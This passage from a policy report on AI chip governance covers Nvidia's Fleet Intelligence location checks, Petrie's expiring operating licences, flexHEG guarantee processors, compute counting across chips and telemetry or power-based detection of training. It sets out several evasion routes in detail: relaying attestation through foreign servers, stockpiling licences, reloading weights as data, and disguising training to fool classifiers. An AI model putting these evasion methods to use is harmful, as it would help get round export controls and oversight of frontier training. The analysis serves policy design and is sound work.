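CSET supports the method, expecting pings to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention in the debate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times report, gives CSET's figure for accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to only about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so this figure assumes a nearby landmark and a very clean connection. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a chip in Hanoi is not in China,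 but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city, so a smuggler could move chips from an approved company to an unapproved one across town without failing a check. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest chip designer, had privately demonstrated software that could locate its chips (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). An Nvidia official said the software would draw on the chips' confidential-computing features and use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as precisely as other internet services do. Customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia added that the software could only read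 data from a chip and could not disable it.

The product is called Fleet Intelligence. When announcing its general availability, Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centres to look after their accelerators. A small program with public source code runs on each server and records power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and the condition of the links between chips. It sends these measurements to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows them to the customer and raises an alert when something goes wrong.

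The service also checks the chips' integrity by attestation, once a day or whenever the customer asks. This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though the rest of the service also works on Hopper chips. Attestation through Fleet Intelligence uses the same kind of signed evidence as weight protection. But according to Nvidia's installation notes, it applies only to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, which excludes any machine using that mode to protect weights.

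On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia said that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. It also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider set of measures as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. At the time, Congress was considering a bill to require location verification.

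A hundred thousand chips is about the size of one very large training cluster, and much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers have already moved. Coverage will grow under the new requirement, but it is hard to say how fast. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no starting date, no list of the chips affected and no penalty for a company that refuses. The requirement applies to neoclouds, which Nvidia can identify, so a reseller who diverts a shipment before it reaches any cloud company never has to install the software.

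Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation to identify Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Hopper, it relies on the server's own report of which chips it contains. Nvidia's public documents don't establish whether the service uses attestation to verify location. The November statement doesn't explain how the tool measures location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country, but the customer assigns machines to them by hand, and the guide describes no timed reply. The only account of timing comes from the official whom Reuters quoted in 2025.

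Attestation without a timer doesn't measure distance. A chip in Shenzhen can sign its daily evidence and send it through a server in Malaysia, and the evidence will arrive with a valid signature and a Malaysian internet address. To rule this out, the landmark has to time the reply that carries the signature. If Nvidia measures the delay to the program on the server and collects the chip's signed evidence separately, it can locate the server and identify the chip, but it can't show that the chip is in that server. Nvidia may well combine the two checks in a version it hasn't described publicly. As documented, though, Fleet Intelligence resembles the inventory-management tools that CSET found insufficiently secure, and Nvidia runs the central service itself, which CSET advises against.

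The tool still has some value. A company that wants to deceive Nvidia now has to keep up a false record day after day, and BIS can compare that record with sales documents and inspections. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the service is free, so honest companies can account for their chips at little cost. The tool also puts Nvidia's software in many data centres, which would make timed, signed replies easier to introduce later.

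### The right place, the wrong customer

Export officials want to know more than a chip's location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three questions: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. A perfect location check would settle only the first.

Remote rental makes this a serious limitation. A Chinese company that can't buy an accelerator may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The chip never leaves the approved data centre, its key is intact and every timed reply arrives promptly, while the customer trains a model from an office in Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location tracking still has some value, because smuggling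 and remote rental are separate routes to the same computing power, and closing one helps even while the other stays open. The article therefore goes too far in rejecting tracking on these grounds. But better location verification also makes renting more attractive to buyers who would otherwise have turned to smugglers.

Better pings wouldn't detect remote customers, because the network traffic between a customer and a rented machine doesn't change the machine's distance from a landmark. Attestation doesn't help much either, because it can prove which chip is running which software but not the customer's name or owners. Officials have to get those from the cloud company, which knows who opened the account and who pays, though a customer can hide behind a shell company there too. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Martin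 reports that the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where location verification is also meant to catch smuggled chips.

Confidential computing makes it harder to answer the third of IAPS's questions, what the customer uses the chip for, because a company that rents out protected machines can't look inside them to see whether a customer is training a prohibited model. The company can still observe how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power they draw. Anything more specific has to come from software that the customer agrees to run and attest, or from a rule that the chip enforces.

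## Operating licences that expire

Location verification can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working while officials decide what to do. Sending it an order to stop wouldn't help, because the smuggler controls every connection to the chip and can block the order. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chip runs for a limited time and then stops unless it receives a new licence. If a smuggler isolates such a chip, it can't receive its next licence and stops working when the current one expires.

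James Petrie turned this idea into a detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). The design is called offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. The owner can get the licence file by email or through a website and carry it to the chip on a portable drive.

### The 2024 design, step by step

A licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The licensing authority signs the file with its private key. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

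The chip stores its own ID, the number of the last licence it used, and any unused licences. The authority's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration. A meter holds the remaining allowance and loses it when the power goes off.

1. The owner sends the authority the chip's ID and whatever else it asks for, such as the chip's location and purpose. If the authority approves, it signs one or more licences, and the owner loads them onto the chip.
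2. After secure boot, the chip looks for a valid, unused licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than the last one used, contain a plausible allowance and carry the authority's signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to the meter and starts work.
5. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

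The chip ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents a chip from using the same licence twice.

Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. That is enough for a design that only turns chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list energy, memory traffic and several kinds of arithmetic as other possible meters, and Ansari, citing RAND, notes that the H100 already has counters for many such quantities. Using several meters makes tampering harder, but the authority must then decide how much of each quantity an honest owner needs.

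### What the chip must already have

The scheme depends on firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Firmware verification is needed to stop an owner from installing firmware that leaves out the licence check, and rollback protection is needed to stop them from going back to older firmware that doesn't require a licence.

The chip needs secure memory to record which licences it has used. The owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory, and even if the record is signed, the owner could save a copy before using a licence and restore it afterwards. Petrie prefers to use the one-way counter that already protects against firmware rollback, but this counter works by burning fuses, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. If it has 100 and burns one per licence, they would last about 20 months with six-day licences. To cover five years, each licence would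 have to last about 18 days.

A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at startup and wait for the authority to sign it. An old licence would be useless because it contains the wrong number. But the chip would need an answer from the authority every time it started.

Petrie estimated about a year for existing chips, assuming that they already have these features. Nvidia's documentation for one version of the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, which requires some secure memory. It doesn't list how much of that memory is free. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. The work would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads.

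These were rough estimates, made without access to the chips' internal designs. Getting the firmware onto chips that Nvidia had already sold could take longer than writing it, because each owner would have to install it and raise the rollback counter. Petrie suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. Neither incentive would persuade a smuggler, so the update would do little about chips already smuggled. It would be more useful on new chips, which could leave the factory with licensing installed and the counter raised.

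Physical attacks are another weakness. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate licensing as easy to implement in firmware but low in resistance to tampering. An attacker might interfere with the meter or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie answered that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

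### What anyone has built since

Apparently nobody has published a demonstration of the 2024 firmware on a data-centre accelerator. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues still described research on licensing for AI hardware as "nascent". Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, verified a related circuit in code-level models of two GPU designs. The circuit waits for an authenticated stop order, so it isn't an expiring licence.

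Nvidia has kept its location software separate from any shut-off mechanism. Outlook Business's *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the company does not present the software as a "kill switch", and the new requirement for foreign neoclouds covers only location verification.

The main advance since 2024 is another design that exists only on paper. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed the scattered security blocks mentioned earlier. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops performing it when the block's own allowance runs out. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

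The blocks use the random-number method. Each block generates a number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The block therefore holds no secret an attacker could extract. This design should resist physical attack much better than firmware, but it can't help with existing chips, and designing new accelerators and replacing older ones takes years.

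### A thousand chips and a late renewal

Suppose each of the 1,000 accelerators in a company's cluster runs at 2 billion cycles a second and receives a licence for 10^15 cycles. The licences last 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. If each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's peak speed in a number format common in AI training, the cluster can perform at most 5 × 10^23 operations on one set of licences.

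On day 0, every chip has one licence running and another in storage. The company loses its internet connection on day 3 and gets it back on day 7. The chips keep working because they check licences locally. They switch to the stored licences late on day 5. When the connection returns, the company requests the next set and has more than four days before the current licences expire.

But the authority has a backlog and doesn't send the new licences until day 13. The chips stop on day 11.6 and stand idle for 34 hours, so the company loses about 34,000 chip-hours. If the cluster is training a model, the company can save its progress beforehand and lose only the time, but if it is running a service for customers, they can't use it for those 34 hours. Training may also stop slightly early, because the chips constantly exchange results and the first one to run out holds up the other 999.

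A power cut on day 2 would have left the company much less time to get new licences. Each chip would have lost the rest of its first licence and started the second immediately, so the cluster would have stopped on day 7.8, about 19 hours after the connection came back on day 7.

A power cut is even more serious with the 2025 security blocks, because it resets every allowance to zero. The company can't keep spare licences for the restart, since each one has to match a number that the block has just generated. If the power fails while the connection is down, the cluster stays off until someone carries the numbers out and the licences back. This is only about 10 kilobytes of data per chip, or 10 megabytes for the whole cluster. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery for emergencies. But some operators isolate their data centres to prevent leaks,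 and they may object to sending out even a few megabytes of random-looking numbers.

### What the chip does at expiry

Both of Petrie's designs stop the chip completely. This is the simplest response to build and test, and it makes a smuggled chip useless. However, it stops legitimate uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, along with prohibited training runs.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider letting the chip continue at reduced capacity. At a tenth of normal speed, some services could keep running, at least for their most urgent users. But a smuggler with 1,000 slowed chips would still have the computing power of 100 normal ones, while using much more electricity and space for each unit of work. The chip could instead slow only certain functions, such as memory transfers. Slowing the connections between chips would hinder large training runs while leaving a small model on a single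 chip mostly unaffected.

Petrie and colleagues develop this idea into the *baseline ruleset*, a fixed set of rules that a flexHEG device falls back on when its licence expires. They compare it to a bill of rights, because the authority can't take away what it permits. It could permit two things:

- Any computation on a small cluster. The device would have to confirm how many chips are connected and that the cluster's links to the outside are too slow for it to join a larger one.
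- Particular workloads on a cluster of any size. An authority would sign a workload as safe in advance, for example a certain model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

If authorities signed most popular models, most chips that run finished models might never need a licence. Owners would apply for one only when they wanted to develop new models. This would be much less intrusive than licensing every chip.

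The permanence that protects owners also makes mistakes hard to correct. An authority can't reliably force owners to update a baseline ruleset, so a loophole in it may stay open for the life of the chip. People may also discover that a model is dangerous long after an authority has signed it as safe. A state that could sign its own workloads could exempt its projects from an international agreement.

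A baseline ruleset suits an agreement that limits very large training runs, because such an agreement doesn't target small clusters. It is less suited to export controls, which are meant to keep the chips themselves from certain buyers. If the baseline permits clusters of eight, a smuggler can still sell 1,000 unlicensed chips as 125 working machines. Stopping unlicensed chips completely is more effective for export controls, and any baseline would have to be very restrictive.

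### Making renewal depend on a check

Expiring licences let an authority enforce checks that would otherwise only provide information. Before signing a chip's next licence, the authority can require a recent timed reply showing that the chip is outside a prohibited country. If the reply is missing or too late, the authority withholds its signature and the chip stops when its stored licences run out. This requires no chip hardware or firmware beyond what licensing and location verification already need, because the authority applies the condition off the chip.

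The regulator can also withhold licences because of facts that no chip can observe. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes that the regulator stop licensing chips that inspectors find missing on an unannounced visit. Petrie and colleagues would allow very large training runs only for developers that had passed an audit. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that the regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence if it linked the chip to a prohibited user. This would give officials some leverage over remote rental, because they could require the cloud company's customer records before renewing its licences.

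Alternatively, the chip can enforce the location rule. Petrie and colleagues describe a flexHEG device that contacts a trusted landmark and restricts itself if it can't show it is in a permitted area. This could work faster than waiting for a licence to expire. Whoever runs the landmarks can also disable a chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make it harder to single out one owner, and a device that accepts landmarks run by several states would depend less on any one state.

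Errors in the check do more harm when enforcement is automatic. In the earlier example of a chip in Hanoi, a busy router could delay a reply enough for an honest owner to fail the check. An inspection would take some of the owner's time, but a blocked renewal would leave them unable to use the chip. It would be better to issue a short licence after a doubtful reply and refuse the next one only if an inspection confirms the problem.

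### Shutting chips down by omission

The main objection to operating licences is that the authority can shut down a chip by not renewing its licence. A government could withhold renewals to put pressure on another country, stopping hospitals, banks and public services that rely on the chips. Renewals could also stop without the authority intending it, for example if it lost its funding or suffered a cyberattack. Petrie points out that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Faulty security blocks could also stop chips that have valid licences. These risks are a serious objection for anyone buying chips for an essential service, and for foreign buyers in particular, whatever the authority currently intends. The objection also applies to Representative Bill Foster's planned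 licensing bill.

Making licences last longer, or letting owners store several, protects honest owners against delays and lost connections, but it gives the same reserve to anyone who breaks the rules. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* treats stockpiling as an attack and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

Another reply is to renew licences well before they expire. Petrie and colleagues propose this for states that voluntarily bind their chips to a shared set of rules. Each state would renew its commitment some time before the old one ends, so that the others have warning if it intends to withdraw. Licensing could work similarly. If licences lasted 90 days and the authority had to issue the next one 60 days before the current one ended, an owner whose renewal was refused would have 60 days to appeal or move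 the service to other hardware.

Under the 2024 design, a smuggler who unplugs a chip just after renewal loses what is left of the current licence but keeps the stored one. That gives the smuggler 90 days of use, or about 5% of a five-year working life. An owner who breaks the rules without moving the chip can use both licences, for up to 150 days. For export controls, this seems a reasonable trade-off for greater reliability, since few buyers would pay much for a chip that will stop within three months. But these licences last too long for Petrie's other purpose, halting AI development quickly if a dangerous capability appeared. That requires licences lasting days, which could also stop a hospital's chips within days.

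*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an alternative for international agreements, in which the country under inspection approves its own licences using a small set of chips known to the outside verifier. The verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so it sees each approval but can't block any. No foreign government can then shut down the country's chips, but the licences only provide a record of approvals, so the verifier has to respond to violations by other means.

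Long licence terms and early renewal protect owners from accidents and give them warning, but they don't help once an authority has firmly decided to refuse renewal. Only a baseline ruleset keeps a service running after that, but it needs much more capable hardware than the 2024 design. A chip that only counts clock cycles can't detect how many other chips it is connected to or whether it is running an approved model.

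## Limiting what a chip may compute

A workload limit requires much more of the hardware than the other three functions, which the module can perform without examining the computation itself. It protects weights by reporting a fingerprint of the software, proves the chip's location by signing a random number, and enforces a licence by checking a signature and counting down a meter.

A fingerprint identifies a training program but doesn't show how long the program will run or how large a model it will produce. Watching a single accelerator doesn't help much either, because training a model, answering users' questions and running many scientific simulations all consist largely of matrix multiplications. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second flexHEG report, notes that each chip in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary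 arithmetic. To cap the run, the hardware must have access to the data and instructions entering each chip, follow results as they pass between thousands of chips, and be able to stop the work.

Software can do part of this. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on records of the code and data loaded for a training run, signed with keys already in the CPU and the accelerator. Such a record is hard to fake, but the owner can train a different model with software that keeps no record. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about a computation without revealing the data. According to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, these proofs still require far too much computation for AI workloads.

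### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The flexHEG designs add a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer next to the accelerator. This processor observes what the accelerator does, checks it against a set of rules and signs a statement of the result. The checks happen on the device, so the developer doesn't have to show anyone the model. Because the processor is separate and fairly simple, its maker could publish its whole design for outsiders to inspect without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

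Petrie and Aarne would like the security module to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 arithmetic units on a Blackwell chip. The module could then recompute random samples of the accelerator's results and detect if the accelerator misreports what it is doing.

These checks are useless if an attacker can feed the guarantee processor false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can read and block this traffic. It can do so without information about the accelerator's internal design, so the chip's designer doesn't have to disclose it.

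The most secure place for the interlock is on the accelerator chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. To save time, they favour putting it on the network interface controller, the card that handles a server's traffic with other servers. Owners can replace this card, and modern versions already contain processors and encryption circuits. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers.

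However, the card handles only traffic that leaves the server. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink, but only 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. In a rack of 72 accelerators joined by NVLink, the card would miss most of the communication. It could read the accelerators' memory directly, but an attacker may be able to fake those readings. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory. This feature protects the weights, but it would also prevent the card from checking the workload this way unless Nvidia made an exception for it.

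Encryption also adds overhead. Petrie and Aarne estimate by calculation that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting traffic to the wider network about 0.5%. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% when training with encrypted NVLink, which suggests that the real overhead could be several times higher.

The interlock is still a design, and nobody appears to have published a test of a working one. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power consumption from outside and cannot control the data path. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that deployment would take two to four years even if adding the parts to existing machines proved straightforward.

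### Counting operations across many chips

Regulators have often used the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. For example, a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To check whether a model exceeds such a threshold, someone has to add up the operations performed by every chip used to train it.

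Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a signed receipt to every intermediate result that records how much computation was used to produce it. Training starts from random weights, so the guarantee processors can trace the receipts back to that point and add up the computation since then. They can then sign a summary that confirms only that the total is below the threshold, which keeps the exact figure and the training method private.

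Petrie and Aarne give the procedure:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID for its chip and sets the chip's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log of all the chips that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

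The total for a result is the sum of the counts in its log. Suppose accelerators A, B and C train a model under a limit of 10^21 operations. At 10^15 operations a second each, they could reach it in just under four days. In units of 10^20 operations, the limit is 10. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if each chip kept only one running total.

| Event | Log | Sum of the log | Single running total |
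|---|---|---|---|
| A does 3 units and sends its result to B | A 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B does 2 units and sends the new result to A | A 3, B 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A, having done 1 more unit, combines B's result with its own | A 4, B 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C does 3 units on another part of the run, and A adds C's result | A 4, B 2, C 3 | 9 | 12 |

The chips have done 9 units, which is within the limit of 10. The single total reaches 12 because A's first 3 units come back from B and A counts them again, so the run would be stopped too early. With separate counts, the chips have 1 unit left. If the limit is an enforced rule, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take the model past 10.

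Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in large transfers. Adding it to short, frequent messages would greatly increase their size, but intermediate machines could combine the counts for groups of chips. A full record of every operation would be much harder to manage because it would grow by about a gigabyte a second in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

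A chip may keep calculating while it sends a long result, so calculations made after the count is logged could affect the data still being sent. To cover this, the interlock can add an allowance to the count in advance and halt the transfer if the chip exceeds it. The method also assumes that each chip's count is right. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use, but an attacker might try to falsify any of these.

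### Computation that escapes the count

Suppose the operator saves the weights after 9 units, clears the chips and loads the file again as "training data". The new log starts at zero, and the model can have almost 10 more units. Petrie and Aarne offer two remedies:

- An auditor inspects outside data and signs its hash, and the guarantee processors record the hash of everything that enters, so that anyone can later compare the two.
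- The system requires proof that the data already existed some time ago. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer who chained ten runs together to reach 10^27 would need more than two years.

Small amounts of data could enter without either check, provided the log records them so that they can't add up unnoticed. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop someone from combining simultaneous runs. Both remedies would also affect honest developers. A company that wanted to train on last week's news or recent user conversations would have to wait or pay for an audit.

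The count can also miss work that leads to no message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. It can overstate a model's training, because the log includes everything that could have influenced a result. If a large model writes a few examples for a small model's training set and the log tracks them, the small model's count includes the large model's entire count.

A developer could also train several models that each stay below the limit and combine them. Many current systems use a "mixture of experts", which sends each input to only some of its component networks. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip running one component has no straightforward way to detect that it is part of a larger system. They expect a system made of smaller components to be less capable, and suggest lowering the limit to account for such combinations. If weights leave the flexHEG devices unencrypted,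 someone could also continue training them on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to improve a model more than about another tenfold increase in computation would, but they have no experiment to support that figure.

### Limits on clusters and bandwidth

A regulator could limit how many chips work together instead of counting operations. Frontier training needs very fast connections between chips, and it is easier to check which chips are exchanging data than what they are computing.

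O'Gara and colleagues compare two versions. The first is the fixed set described earlier, which the manufacturer assembles as a single pod. The second is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may connect to. A trusted authority can raise or lower the cap, and each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with.

The encrypted links that protect weights in transit could also enforce the cap. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor then requests the public keys of the chips on its list from an authority. The processors use these keys to exchange the session keys that encrypt their traffic. If the authority withholds a public key, the chips can't exchange readable data.

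| Limit | What the hardware must observe | Legitimate work it can block | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per model | Each chip's work, all transfers between chips and all outside data | Training above the limit, or on new data that nobody has audited | Disguised inputs, combinations of smaller models |
| Fixed set | Which chips are in the pod, and the bandwidth leaving it | Any job too large for one pod, including simulations | Training methods that need little communication |
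| Adjustable cap on cluster size | The identity of every chip exchanging data | Any job above the cap until the authority raises it | A few compromised chips that link separate clusters |
| Bandwidth cap | How much data passes between chips | Simulations and large models that communicate heavily | Training methods that need little communication |

A cluster cap limits how fast a developer can train a model, but not the total computation used. At 10^15 operations a second each, 1,000 chips would take more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. That delay makes the cap a reasonable substitute for counting operations, provided the developer can't link several clusters. Faster chips would shorten the time, so the authority would have to lower the cap with each new generation of chips.

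The cap is hard to enforce because a network switch or accelerator usually has information only about its immediate neighbours. The operator's management software covers the whole cluster, but the operator could alter it. Chips also fail often in large clusters, so a fixed set of chips needs a secure way to accept replacements.

An attacker may need to compromise only a few chips, because separate clusters could each train on part of the data and use those chips to pass averaged updates between them. Decentralised training is a larger problem in the long run, because it reduces the communication needed between clusters. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to weaken cluster limits and workload checks much more than location verification or licensing.

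A regulator could slow the chip down instead of restricting its connections. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 whose circuits could restrict parts of its own memory system. Cutting one part of the chip's cache to an eighth of its normal capacity reduced performance by 80% while a language model was processing a prompt. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect while the model was generating an answer. Each mechanism would need fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a modern accelerator. The simulations covered running models but not training them. The design also relies on another system to decide when to slow the chip, which seems harder than building the mechanism that slows it.

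### Tests of recognising training

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower task of telling whether a chip is training a model at all. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and collecting the readings caused no measurable slowdown. An earlier method that used a detailed profiling tool added 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

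They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing small amounts of training into a stream of ordinary requests. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. The hardest cases were on single chips, where the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It caught only 43–87% of these when the disguise was new to it. The result for several chips matters more for limits on frontier training, but the tests used no more than eight chips at a time.

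These results depend on the counter readings being genuine, but the operator's own software normally collects them. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a protected path from the counters to the monitoring program, signed readings that nobody can replay, and secure boot for the program. The security module already provides much of what the signatures and secure boot require, but the protected path would be new.

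An inspector could avoid trusting the chip by measuring its electricity supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, a classifier caught at least 99% of training under three disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which updates a small set of added weights between ordinary requests. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade detection more often. They tested only one chip.

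A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could hide up to 73% of five-minute periods by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. The method hasn't yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

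None of these methods counts operations. They could support a rule against all training at a site declared to run only finished models, but they can't distinguish a permitted training run from one just over a threshold. An inspector could combine their results with the number of chips and the hours of training to calculate an upper limit on the operations performed. Outside meters can't stop a run, but for this calculation they may be more practical than a guarantee processor, which nobody has built.

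### Verification, commitments and enforced rules

A workload limit can work in three ways, which Petrie and colleagues distinguish by what happens when somebody tries to exceed it.

With *verification*, the chip only supplies evidence. Accelerators A, B and C could carry on to 11 units, but they couldn't then produce a signed statement that the model had used fewer than 10. Any penalty would have to come from a regulator or another party to the agreement. A developer that wants to prove it has trained no model above the limit must account for all its chips, including idle ones, because an unreported chip could have contributed to a secret run.

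A *binding commitment* is a rule that owners impose on their own chips for a fixed time and can't cancel early. The chips can prove to others that the commitment is in force. For example, two rival developers could each commit to the limit of 10 for six months, provided the other did the same.

With *enforced rules*, the chip blocks prohibited work whether or not its owner has agreed to them. This can restrain someone who doesn't fear punishment, but it gives whoever sets the rules considerable power over the owner.

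Verification is technically easier than commitments or enforced rules. The owner can install new checks voluntarily, since each signed statement can show which version the chip used. A casing that reveals tampering may be enough, because inspectors can respond once they find it. Commitments and enforced rules have to stop even an owner who is willing to break the casing openly, so the chip must disable itself before the owner can get past them.

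As with location checks, errors do more harm when enforcement is automatic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, if a fleet of 10,000 chips was only running finished models, the classifier would wrongly flag around 300 of them at a time. Current classifiers are therefore better suited to choosing what to inspect than to controlling chips directly.

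Petrie and colleagues also concede that a chip can't detect intent. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The chip also can't detect what happens to the answer after it leaves. A guarantee processor can apply a rule only if the permitted and prohibited computations differ technically. It could enforce a maximum number of operations, but not a ban on helping criminals. To enforce such a ban, Petrie and colleagues would rely on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

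## Which parts one module can share, and what sharing saves

A guarantee processor on the data path is the most demanding part any of the four functions needs, but three of them can work without it. How much a common module saves therefore depends on which parts the functions share and whether those are the expensive ones.

### Parts and functions

The table shows what each function needs. The last column applies to a limit that the hardware enforces, such as a cap on the operations used to train one model.

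| Component | Weight protection | Location verification | Operating licence | Workload limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Required | Required | Useful | Required |
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | Required | Useful | Required | Required |
| Secure memory for records that change often | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Useful | Useful |
| Clock or cycle counter | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Required | Useful |
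| Data-path access | Useful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Required |
| Secure enclosure | Useful | Useful | Useful | Required |
| Outside servers | Required: key server | Required: landmarks | Required: licence issuer | Useful: directory of chip keys, data auditors |

Identity and firmware checks matter to all four functions. A licence can use a fixed ID number instead of a secret key, but a key lets the authority confirm that the chip named in a request is the one answering. For location checks, signed firmware mainly helps to keep the key secret. Petrie's scattered security blocks are the exception, because their circuits check licences without a secret key or firmware.

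Licences need some measure of time or use. A cycle counter is the simplest, but Petrie and colleagues noted in their 2024 interim report that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle and save up its allowance, so they suggested requiring usage reports. A real-time clock avoids the problem but needs a battery, which the tamper sensors in an enclosure need anyway.

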